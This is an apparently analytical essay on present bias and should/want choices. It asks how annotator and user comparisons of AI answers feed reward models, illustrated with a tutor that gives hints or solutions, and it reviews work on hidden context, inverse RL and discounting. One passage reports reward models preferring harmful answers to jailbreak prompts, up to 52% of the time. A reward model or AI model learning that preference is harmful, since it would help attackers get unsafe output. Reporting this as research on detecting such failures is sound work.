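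People might also order vegetables because they like to think of themselves as people who eat them. Ordering at a table in the shop, in front of research assistants, may have encouraged this, but the customers also made their swaps in front of a delivery person. If they had ordered the vegetables mainly for show, we would expect many of them to go uneaten. In Los Angeles, customers reported eating 85% of their fruit and vegetables within three days, almost the same share as for sweets and salty snacks (84%). They may have exaggerated, but their reports give no sign that they ordered the healthy food for show. A wish to be healthier is also a real preference, even if it is hard to act on.

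### Regretting too much restraint

Regret could help to settle the question if people look back and wish they had kept to their plans. But Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that although people regret indulging at first, they often come to regret having been too sensible. Hyperopia, or long-sightedness, is their term for giving up too much pleasure for the sake of the future.

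In the working-paper version, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 travellers and park visitors to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. People who had chosen work rated their regret at 2.0 out of 7 if they made the choice last week, and at 3.4 if they made it at least five years ago. Among those who had chosen pleasure, regret was 2.2 for last week's choices and 1.4 for the older ones. People also felt less guilt about pleasure they had chosen long ago, and a stronger sense of having missed out when they had chosen work long ago.

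Each group contained different people, and they chose which event to recall. Someone recalling a time years ago when she chose work may well remember missing a friend's wedding, and is less likely to remember an ordinary Tuesday evening. A second study avoids much of this problem because everyone thought about a winter break from university. Students regretted not working or saving enough during last week's break, but regretted not enjoying themselves enough during the previous year's. Among 24 alumni thinking back 40 years, regret about missed enjoyment was stronger still, though people who attend a fortieth reunion may have done well enough not to wish they had studied more.

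Thinking about distant regret can also change what people choose now. In another experiment, 122 students chose between two prizes in a real lottery, a voucher for a chain of drugstores and a subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of those who simply picked a prize, 40% chose the magazine. The share was 34% among those who first thought about what they would regret the next day, and 68% among those who first thought about what they would regret in ten years. Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia* describes two later field experiments, at a shopping mall and around Thanksgiving, in which thinking about long-term regret also led shoppers to buy more pleasurable things and spend more.

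These results are a problem for the long-run criterion, which is appealing partly because of the idea that a person would agree with her plan at any time except the moment of temptation. A student who plans in November to study over the holiday, and does so, may wish a year later that she hadn't.

One good reply is that regret is a poor guide to which option was better, because a person can easily picture the party she missed but would find it much harder to picture how her life would have gone if she had failed the exam. Another is that the finding applies only to some choices, as Keinan and Kivetz say. They distinguish dilemmas, in which both options have real value, from lapses, in which a person knows what is best and gives in anyway. People who oversleep or keep smoking don't later feel that they would have missed out by getting up on time or quitting. In Columbia Business School's *Let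 Them Eat Cake*, Kivetz also limits the result to everyday choices in which the right answer isn't always clear.

Advance choices don't always favour restraint. Keinan and Kivetz describe research by Kivetz and Simonson in which people chose a luxury prize over cash of equal or greater value because they knew they would spend the cash on necessities. They committed to the luxury when the prize was a long way off but changed their minds when it was close. Present bias can't explain a reversal in this direction. Anyone who trusts advance choices in general should accept that these people were right to choose the luxury. Someone who trusts advance choices only when they favour the should option is relying on her own view of what is good for people.

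## Is comparing two AI answers more like choosing for later or for now?

Comparing two AI answers is partly like choosing for later and partly like choosing for now. A paid annotator won't use either answer, so she doesn't share the student's wish to be finished with calculus by midnight. But she reads both answers as she compares them, and a friendly, fluent answer is pleasant to read whether or not it helps the student pass the exam. No published study appears to have had the same people choose between the same AI answers once for now and once for later, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions.

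The comparison also depends on who makes it, since users as well as annotators tell developers what they prefer. Some users compare two answers to their own question. On compar:IA, a French government website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and picks one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, all from unpaid visitors. Other users state their preferences in advance, such as by telling a tutor at the start of term to give only hints.

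| | Paid annotator | User voting on her own question | User setting preferences in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will someone use the answer? | At a time she doesn't know, if ever | Now | Later |
| Who will use it? | Someone else | She will | She will |
| Does she live with the consequences? | No | Yes, but mostly after she votes | Yes, later |
| What does she have in front of her? | Two complete answers | Two complete answers | No answers, only her idea of them |

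The user setting preferences is most like the office worker ordering fruit for next week, and the voter is most like the same worker when the snacks arrive. But even the voter is not a perfect match. Schools and universities use compar:IA a lot, and a pupil in a lesson about AI may ask a question just to see what happens, so she loses nothing if she picks the less useful answer.

### When someone will use the answer

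The snack experiments changed the date and kept the menu the same, while the nearest equivalent for AI changes the question. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied personal requests, such as whether to leave a job. The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed everyone two answers to each of ten prompts. One answer came from an ordinary model and tended to tell the user what to think or do. The other came from a version of the same model trained to leave more of the judgement to the user.

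One group chose the answer they would prefer, and they picked the less directive one 46% of the time. The other group chose as if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and reach their own interpretation, and they picked the less directive one 53% of the time.

We would expect a difference in this direction if the directive answer is a want option, ending the user's uncertainty now but leaving her no better at making decisions. But the difference is small, and the second group's instructions almost described the answer they were supposed to pick. Even so, 47% of that group's choices went to the other answer. The significance tests also treat nearly 2,000 choices as independent, although each person made ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

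More importantly, this experiment couldn't have found a preference reversal. The two groups contained different people, and the researchers didn't tell either group when the answer would be needed. Both groups also read prompts from strangers, so both made their comparisons at a distance.

Another part of the same project comes closer to showing a conflict within one person. Fifty-two people shared their chat histories and then saw a report on how often they had asked AI to make judgements for them. Thirty-five expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to rely on AI less for judgements. One participant wrote that under stress they tended to let AI decide, but wanted to figure things out for themselves once life went back to normal.

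That sounds a lot like planning to eat fruit and then taking the chocolate, but intentions are easy to state, and nobody checked whether these people changed their behaviour. The wording may have encouraged them too, since the report contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few people would like to find that they had mostly done the first.

### Who will use it

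People often give advice that they wouldn't follow. Danziger, Montal and Barkan (2012), in *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice*, asked 115 students to imagine choosing a partner for an assignment worth 40% of a course grade. Ben usually finishes on time but doesn't always make people feel comfortable giving their views. Adam usually makes people feel comfortable but doesn't always finish on time. Of the students choosing for themselves, 52.4% picked Adam, while 76% of those advising a fellow student recommended him.

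Danziger and colleagues explain the gap with construal level theory, under which another person's problem is psychologically distant even if it is happening today. In a later experiment, they asked advisers to consider what they would choose in the same situation, and the recommendations became more pragmatic. Advisers apparently don't ask themselves this unless prompted. Two further studies found a gap between advice and choice in decisions with real consequences.

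"Idealistic" and "should" mean different things, so the advisers' preference for the idealistic option doesn't show that annotators will favour should options. Danziger and colleagues call Adam the idealistic choice because he respects other people's opinions. But Milkman and colleagues define should and want options by timing, and by that definition Adam looks more like the want option, because he makes the work more pleasant while it lasts, whereas Ben protects the grade. The advisers were more principled than the choosers, but they may have given less weight to the long-term benefit.

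People may also simplify more when they give advice. Gonzalez, summarising his 1999 paper with Kray, says that people tend to focus on one prominent attribute when they advise others, but try to deal with the tradeoffs when they choose for themselves. Danziger and colleagues add that advisers tend to pick a socially important attribute, and that advisers in later work by Kray recommended what they thought most people would prefer.

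If annotators do the same, their choices depend a lot on which attribute comes to mind first. Whether that is learning or answering the question, they are unlikely to weigh relief tonight carefully against marks in June, as the calculus student has to.

A review, *Advice versus choice* (2015), finds that advisers with no financial interest tend to lean paternalistically towards caution. But when people choose treats for others, they seem to lean the other way. *Goal Management in Sequential Choices* (Laran, 2010) found in six experiments that people made more indulgent choices for family or friends than for themselves. In one of the experiments, which the news report *Apples for me, Doritos for you* (2010) describes, participants made four choices in a row from 16 foods, such as raisins, celery sticks, chocolate bars and doughnuts. Laran argues that people balance virtuous and indulgent picks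 when choosing for themselves, but concentrate on giving pleasure when choosing for someone else.

Polman and Vohs (2016) describe choices for others as both more idealistic and more pleasure-seeking than choices for oneself. In one of their examples, people encouraging a friend to go on a blind date imagine how exciting it could be, while people deciding whether to go themselves imagine an awful evening with a boring partner. Both tendencies could come from paying less attention to practical drawbacks when someone else will face them.

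Which tendency is stronger may depend on the chooser's role. Someone advising on a dilemma wants to recommend the right thing, while someone bringing a friend a snack wants the friend to enjoy it. This is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways, but it matters for annotators because their instructions can put them in either role. An annotator asked which answer will help a student learn is giving advice, while one asked which answer the student would like is doing something closer to choosing a gift.

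*Sherpa* (2026), a paper on a tutoring model, used the first kind of question, with 96 high-school teachers judging which of two short tutor responses taught better. In 960 judgements, they chose the model trained to adapt its teaching 728 times and the ordinary model 187 times, with 45 ties. Of the 96 teachers, 87 chose the trained model more often than the ordinary one. So people who will never use an answer can largely agree about it when the question is about teaching. But no teachers were asked which response students would like, and no students made the same comparisons, so the experiment can't show how much the question mattered. A minority of teachers preferred the ordinary model's response because the other explanation might overwhelm a student, the sort of immediate drawback that someone who won't use the answer could easily miss.

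### Who lives with the consequences

The annotator doesn't sit the exam, which protects her from present bias but also means she never finds out whether her choice was right. If the student found the hint confusing and gave up, the annotator will go on preferring similar hints.

The user who votes on answers to her own question will live with the result, but she votes before she knows what it is. She has read the answers and perhaps asked a follow-up question, but she hasn't yet handed in the problem sheet or taken the exam. Like the grocery customer at the door, she can only forecast the later benefit. So neither her vote nor the annotator's judgement provides much direct evidence about long-term benefits.

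*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026), an analysis of students' conversations with AI about programming, found that students were least likely to continue productively after a direct answer. That fits the idea that getting a full solution leaves the student worse off later. But continuing a conversation isn't the same as learning, and the paper cautions that a direct answer may simply have settled an easy question.

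*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) likewise warns that the teaching style a student prefers may not be the one that best helps them learn. Its data can't show how often the two differ, because language models played the students. A useful study would have real students choose between two answers, give some of them the answer they didn't pick, and test them all weeks later.

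### Seeing the answers together

The Amsterdam employees chose from the same six snacks on both occasions, so seeing the options together can't explain why their choices changed, and it didn't prevent the change. Seeing options together could still matter for AI, because an annotator or a voter sees two answers while an ordinary user normally sees one.

One would naturally expect a second answer to help the should option, because long-term benefits are hard to judge in isolation and easier to see by contrast. A student who receives only a full solution may just be glad to have it. If she also sees a hint, she may notice that the solution has done all her work for her.

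But a virtuous alternative can also have the opposite effect. Experiments in *Vicarious Goal Fulfillment* found that people were more likely to choose an indulgent food when the menu included a healthy item. The effect was stronger among people with more self-control. The proposed explanation is that the presence of the healthy item partly satisfies a person's wish to eat well, so she feels free to choose the indulgent one. This is close to the licensing that Khan and Dhar found, except that people don't have to plan to make a virtuous choice next week. Like licensing, it should affect a student more than an annotator.

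The one available comparison of AI answers found no conflict between ratings and side-by-side choices. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), one group of participants rated answers, and a second group then chose between pairs of them. In 196 of 290 choices (67.6%), the second group preferred the answer that took account of what the user had implied, which agreed with the earlier ratings. However, the researchers picked the pairs after seeing those ratings, so they were likely to find agreement. There is also no obvious reason to call either kind of answer a should option, because picking up on what someone means is usually good for them both now and later.

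### What people ask for in advance

People who set preferences in advance often ask for worthy things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people had written for an imaginary AI model, taken from PRISM, a public dataset collected in 2023. About half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. People wrote about 40 words on average, without much deliberation, so their answers show what came to mind rather than a considered plan.

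Many people also distinguished between what the AI should do by default and on request. A student might ask the AI to give hints by default and full solutions on request. This is sensible if she sometimes has a good reason to want a solution, but it doesn't commit her to using the hints, because she can still ask for the solution at eleven at night.

Two studies from 2026 compare what people say they want with what they choose. Neither varies the delay, so they can't show a should/want reversal, but they show how hard it is to interpret a gap between what people say and what they choose.

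Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work to make 750 comparisons between hypothetical emails, choosing from each pair the one they would rather have AI draft. The 16 emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Effort had a correlation of about 0.6 with how strongly people preferred help with an email, and urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when the participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

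The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so people considered them almost equally important. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is therefore too strong. A rule based on the stated ranks predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour. The researchers seem to have calculated the behavioural weights from the same comparisons they used to test that rule, which would inflate its score.

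They suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. The second reason resembles a should/want conflict, in which people give a respectable motive instead of a more comfortable one. But the participants may have been right about themselves. The emails were imaginary, so nobody felt time pressure when choosing. If Loewenstein is right that people underestimate the effect of states they aren't in, urgency could matter far more with a real deadline an hour away. The ranking would then be a better guide than the comparisons.

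*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM for a much larger test. The 1,396 participants in the analysis first rated how important various qualities were in an AI's answers. Helpfulness and factual accuracy averaged highest, at about 90 out of 100. Participants then questioned several models at once and rated the answers from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 ratings in all.

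The ratings were related to some features that the survey hadn't mentioned. Among answers to the same prompt, ratings rose by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of extra length and by 1.9 points for each standard deviation of extra lists and headings. They fell by 2.1 points for each standard deviation of extra refusal and disclaimer language. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, even though people had given safety an average importance of 80.

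The researchers tested whether people who said they cared more about a quality also rewarded it more in their ratings. When they measured the quality from the text, for instance by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content, they found no clear relationship. When they used other participants' opinions of each model instead, they found that people who put more weight on factual accuracy gave higher ratings to models that others considered accurate. So these results are poor evidence that people stop applying their stated values when they judge real answers. Part of the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they reward arises because counting numbers and names is a bad way to measure accuracy.

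A preference for longer answers is not necessarily a preference for a want option. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, because the dataset capped the length, and an extra sentence in an answer that short may well contain something useful. Participants also seem to have known something about their own tastes, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

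Stating a priority before the conversation also differs from making an advance choice, because the survey asked what matters in AI generally, whereas an advance choice is between particular options for a particular time. The survey and the ratings differ mainly in how abstract they are, which construal level theory attributes to psychological distance. The researchers propose a future experiment that changes this distance directly.

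### Far from the exam but close to the text

An annotator comparing two AI answers is far from their consequences, but she experiences their tone, length and fluency immediately. In the snack experiments, an employee choosing between an apple and a Mars bar for next week was far from the consequences too, but she also couldn't enjoy either snack yet, whereas the annotator has already read both answers when she chooses.

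*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that this immediate experience can strongly affect votes on compar:IA. From March 2026, when a visitor typed an opening question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually on the screen, or showed the stored answer all at once. Visitors saw 265 texts both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes (those that weren't ties) when they appeared gradually, and only 29% when they appeared all at once.

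The voters gave reasons that had nothing to do with the display. They were more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect, and less likely to call it complete, although the wording was identical. So an annotator's explanation may sound like a judgement about long-term benefits even when something more immediate influenced her. If she says an answer was "more complete", that doesn't prove she was thinking about the student's exam.

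The voters may have assumed that an instant answer was a stock reply, or skimmed it while the other model was still writing, so they weren't necessarily choosing the answer they enjoyed more. Waiting for an answer didn't by itself make voters detectably more likely to favour it. The experiment shows that the way an answer arrives can change how people judge its content, but it doesn't show that they prefer pleasant answers to useful ones.

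In the tutor example, suppose as before that the solution would give the student 75 units of relief tonight and the hint would give her 100 units of benefit later, so the hint is better for her by 25. Suppose also that the annotator finds the solution 4 units more pleasant to read, because it is neat and complete while the hint stops abruptly. If the annotator cares about a stranger's outcome a tenth as much as about her own experience, the hint's advantage shrinks to 2.5, which is less than 4, and she picks the solution. If she follows her instructions and gives the student's interests full weight, the advantage stays at 25 and she picks the hint.

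A student with a β of 0.5 also picks the solution tonight, since the 100 units count as only 50 to her. But she and the careless annotator would respond to different changes. If the developer rewrote the hint to be as pleasant to read as the solution, the annotator would switch to it, while the student would still pick the solution so she could go to bed. If the problem sheet were due next month instead of tomorrow, the student might switch to the hint, but the annotator would have no reason to.

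Sometimes the should option is the more pleasant one to read, as when the hint is warm and encouraging and the full solution is a dense page of algebra. When the two answers are equally pleasant to read and the annotator understands what the student needs, her choice should be close to what the student would choose in September. When one is more pleasant, she may pick the solution for its polish or the hint for its friendliness without thinking much about the exam.

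## What does a reward model learn from comparisons made at a distance?

When annotators compare two answers they won't use, a reward model learns which one looks better to people with no immediate need for it. If annotators judge as people do when choosing for later, present bias won't affect the ranking. But if a developer adds votes from users who need an answer tonight, either answer can rank higher, depending on how many votes of each kind the developer collects.

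The previous section gave several reasons why annotators may not resemble people choosing for later. The calculation below assumes that they do. It uses invented numbers for illustration and is not a published result.

### Pooling advance and immediate comparisons

As before, the hint gives the student 75 fewer units of relief tonight (c) and 100 more units of benefit later (g), and her β of 0.5 halves the value of anything in the future. So the hint is ahead by 0.5 × (100 − 75) = 12.5 units in an advance comparison and behind by 75 − 0.5 × 100 = 25 units in an immediate one.

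The Bradley–Terry model also needs a value for how noisy people's choices are. Suppose that 25 units of value correspond to a difference of 1 in score. People then choose the hint 62% of the time in advance comparisons, where it scores 0.5 higher, and 27% of the time in immediate comparisons, where it scores 1 lower.

If the records don't include when someone will use the answer, the reward model has to fit both kinds of comparison with a single difference in score.

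| Share of advance comparisons | Hint wins | Hint's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.22 |
| 65% | 50% | about 0 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 62% | 0.50 |

With an equal mix, the solution gets a slightly higher score. The hint overtakes it when about 65% of the comparisons are made in advance. The student's preferences are the same in every row, so the developer has changed the ranking just by changing where she gets her data.

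The tipping point depends on the assumptions. It would be close to 50% if people almost never chose against their preference, and close to two thirds if their choices were very noisy. It would be 50% if annotators gave the student's future full weight instead of halving it, because they would then choose the hint in 73% of their comparisons.

A small difference in score can have a large effect on the finished tutor. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual training objective, which rewards the language model for high scores but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose the tutor originally gave hints and solutions equally often, and the solution has a score 0.22 higher than the hint. The trained tutor would give the solution 55% of the time with a penalty of strength 1, and about 99% of the time with a penalty of strength 0.05. *Distortion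 of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that as the developer relaxes the penalty, the model puts all of its probability on the top-ranked answer. A nearly even split among voters can therefore produce a tutor that almost never gives hints.

### What the two kinds of comparison reveal

A developer who knows which comparisons were for later and which were for now can fit them separately. If s is the number of units of value that make a difference of 1 in score (25 here), the two leads are:

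- Advance: β(g − c)/s = 0.5
- Immediate: (βg − c)/s = −1

Since β and s are both positive, the advance lead has the same sign as g − c, so a positive advance lead means the hint is better for the student overall, however present-biased she is. (Someone who trusts immediate choices would reject this standard, for the reasons given earlier.) We can't tell this from the immediate lead alone. If 27% of immediate choices go to the hint, the student may be passing up the better option, or she may have no present bias and be right to prefer the solution.

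The two leads together still aren't enough to determine β. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − β)c/s = 1.5, which could come from a strong bias and a little relief or from a mild bias and a lot of relief. The values in each row of the next table give exactly the same predicted choices, 62% for the hint in advance and 27% on the spot.

| Assumed β | Relief given up (c) | Later benefit (g) | Overall advantage of the hint (g − c) |
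|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 187.5 | 203.1 | 15.6 |

More comparisons of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of the 62% and 27% figures. She can choose the better answer for this student without knowing β. But suppose she must use one answer for two students, and the solution is 20 units better for the second. Then the hint is the better compromise in the first two rows, but the solution is better in the third.

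The developer could work out β if she had a separate measure of c. For example, she could observe what the student picks when the exam has been cancelled and the hint has no later benefit. The hint's lead is then −c/s, or −3 if c is 75, and the student picks it about 5% of the time. With c known, the gap of 1.5 between the other two leads gives a β of 0.5. The estimate would be rough unless she had a lot of data, because the student would pick the hint about 8% of the time if β were 0.4 and about 2% of the time if it were 0.6.

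Economists call this an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something changes the later payoff but not the immediate one. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study such restrictions for people who make a series of choices and foresee their own present bias. They prove that the restrictions usually reveal both β and the steady discount, but that precise estimates are difficult because the restrictions don't capture preference reversals well. This is a reason to look for data that contain reversals directly, such as advance and immediate comparisons of the same answers.

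If the developer already knew β, she would learn more from an inconsistent student than from a consistent one. A student with no present bias has the same lead in both kinds of comparison, so she can work out only the difference g − c. If β is below 1, the two leads differ, and she can use them to work out both c and g. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites a related finding by Chan and colleagues (2021) that modelling the structure of people's irrationality can improve estimates of what they want.

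### When nobody recorded the time of use

The developer usually has no such labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed, and the day of the week. The time at which somebody will use the answer also fits the definition, though they don't discuss it.

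They prove that with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a scoring method from elections. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. If there are only two answers, the one that wins more often ranks first, but with three or more, the order of two answers can depend on which others are in the data.

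Suppose the hint wins 45% of comparisons with the solution, as in the equal mix above, and the developer adds a third answer, a set of ten practice problems. If the hint beats the problems 80% of the time and the solution beats them 65% of the time, the hint's average win rate is 62.5% and the solution's is 60%. The hint now ranks first, even though most people still choose the solution over the hint.

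A Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users are well off, and that mentioning the grant loses each of them 1 unit in wasted time but gives each poorer user 20 units. Mentioning it gains 3.2 units per user on average, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

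The learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds independent random noise of the same kind to every answer. The time of use doesn't meet this condition, because choosing for now consistently favours the want option over the should option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

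Under certain assumptions about the data, a later paper, *The Sign Estimator* (2025), shows that when comparisons are pooled, the standard method estimates a weighted average of people's utilities, with less weight on anyone who strongly favours one of the two answers. In the tutor example, this slightly reduces the influence of the immediate comparisons, in which the preference is stronger. The hint therefore overtakes the solution at 65% advance comparisons, whereas a plain average of 12.5 and −25 would require two thirds.

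*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recovering the true average by recording how long people take to choose, since they tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times, to adapt a reward model to kinds of people it hasn't seen before. These methods address a weakness of pooling, but they wouldn't remove present bias. With an equal mix of comparisons, the true average is −6.25 units, which still favours the solution, because half of the valuations come from a student who counts June at half its value.

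The average over hidden contexts is a sensible target when the contexts are different people whose interests all matter, but it is harder to defend when they are the same student in September and in November. Averaging treats her preferences as if they belonged to two people with equal claims, and the dispute about advance and immediate choices is over whether the two sets of preferences deserve equal weight.

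### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward models estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's judgements. They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was more harmless.

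First they trained ordinary reward models and checked how often each one preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. Nobody had asked annotators to trade helpfulness against safety, so the 25% came from how the data were pooled.

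The new method detected the mixture. In one version, the written answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. In the best case, scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful preferences from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 68% to 66%.

The models in this experiment are now old, but the theory doesn't depend on them. A similar method might flag homework requests as ones on which people disagree. The developer wouldn't learn from it that the disagreement was about time, and it would have little data if she had only one pair of answers. This is because a 45% win rate could result from everyone being nearly indifferent or from about half of the voters strongly favouring each answer.

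### Other causes of the same votes

Inattention can produce the same 45%. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when people can't attend to everything, their choices depend on the real difference between two answers, shrunk by inattention, plus a default leaning that doesn't shrink. Suppose an annotator would give the hint a lead of 1 if she read carefully, but she gives the answers only a fifth of the attention needed and leans towards neat, complete answers by 0.4. The hint's lead becomes 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 = −0.2, so she chooses it 45% of the time.

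None of these annotators is present-biased, and they would choose the hint if they thought about it, yet the reward model ranks the solution first. The paper argues that more labels of the same kind can't make up for information people didn't take in. A developer who saw the 45% and blamed impatient users would try to solve the wrong problem.

An annotator's mood or tiredness may also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change the same person's judgements over a session, and proposes a way to audit data for this. Hunger's effect on snack choices makes the idea plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how large any effect on annotators is.

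Annotators also have to guess what happens after the conversation ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people who compare two unfinished sequences of events are partly judging how each will continue. A chess player who only cares about winning will prefer the game in which she has just captured the queen. A reward model trained on her choice may learn that capturing queens is valuable in itself.

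An annotator comparing a hint with a solution may care only about the student's learning but pick the solution because she expects the student to give up on the hint. If she is wrong, the reward model will learn her mistake as a preference for solutions. Marklund and Van Roy propose a model with two parts, one for what the person values along the way and one for how good she believes the final position to be. They prove that, under their assumptions, this model recovers her goals even if her beliefs are false. The proof assumes that people add up rewards over time without favouring the present, so it covers mistaken forecasts but not present bias.

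### Inferring preferences from inconsistent behaviour

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models present bias directly, using hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. With k at 1 and delays in days, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only 110/2, or $55, now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because both amounts are then discounted by almost the same factor.

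In their example, Alice and Beth walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice, who is naive about her present bias, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but she passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated about hers, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. An observer who assumed that people always act on their preferences would find both walks puzzling, because each woman could have taken a shorter route to where she ended up.

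Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how steeply they discount, and how randomly they act. The program gives more weight to the people whose choices would better match the observed walk. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another afterwards, so a doughnut can be tempting even when another lunch would be better.

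In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café overall. A version that assumed she was consistent inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as chance.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same behaviour. Of the 50 who saw these three lunches, 54% said she preferred the café. That majority of about four people could easily be chance, so the close match with 59% isn't strong evidence for the program. But the result does suggest that many people don't simply count visits when they work out what someone likes.

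The other tests show that people's explanations depend heavily on background knowledge. One group of 120 people had already seen the person go to the café twice, and knew that she wasn't mistaken about what was open. They rated temptation as the best explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned ordinary tastes and mistaken beliefs (perhaps Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop) more often than temptation.

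The program's judgements were similar to those of human judges, but this agreement is a weak test, because people may share the same wrong theory of why others eat doughnuts. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

### Limits that more data can't remove

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what anyone could learn from such behaviour with unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a person's rewards from her actions, can't recover them completely even if she discounts steadily. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and they differ by amounts that depend only on the person's situation. This ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best actions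 for her in the same environment, because the same actions are best under all of these reward functions.

For people who discount in any other way, the ambiguity is more serious. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a woman can buy a gym membership for 1 unit. If she then exercises, she loses 16 units and later gains 30. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Without discounting, she would gain 13 units by carrying out the plan.

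Suppose a second woman, who isn't in the paper, gets 1 unit of pleasure from having a membership, loses 1 unit if she exercises, and gets no later benefit from exercising. For her, too, buying is worth 1 more than staying at home, and exercising is worth 1 less than leaving. If both women are naive and equally noisy, they will make each choice with the same probability. But a friend who wanted to help should encourage only the first woman to exercise.

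Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps. For almost any reward function, another produces the same behaviour in someone who discounts hyperbolically but makes different actions best for someone who discounts at a constant rate. This is true even if the observer knows exactly how the person they are observing discounts.

This is consistent with the earlier result that advance comparisons reveal which answer is better. Buying a membership doesn't commit either woman to exercising, so an observer who only watches their behaviour never sees them make a binding choice for later. If both had to choose at home between a plan to exercise and a plan to buy the membership and leave, the first would choose to exercise and the second to leave. Comparisons of whole plans can therefore contain information that behaviour doesn't.

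Another possible remedy is to observe people in different circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward learned from observations in sufficiently different environments can carry over to new ones, even when the reward isn't fully known. Changing the exam date would be one way to vary the environment, but the proof would have to be extended to people with present bias before a developer could rely on it here.

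### Learning only from what people do now

Many online platforms learn almost entirely from immediate choices. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guests loved the crisps or were hoping someone would take the bowl away.

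In their model, a user looks at one item after another. A thoughtful self gets value v from each item for as long as she remains interested, and after each item she is still interested with probability q. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. With probability p, an item also hooks an impulsive self, who moves straight to the next item whether or not the thoughtful self wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

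- Length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Benefit to the thoughtful self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

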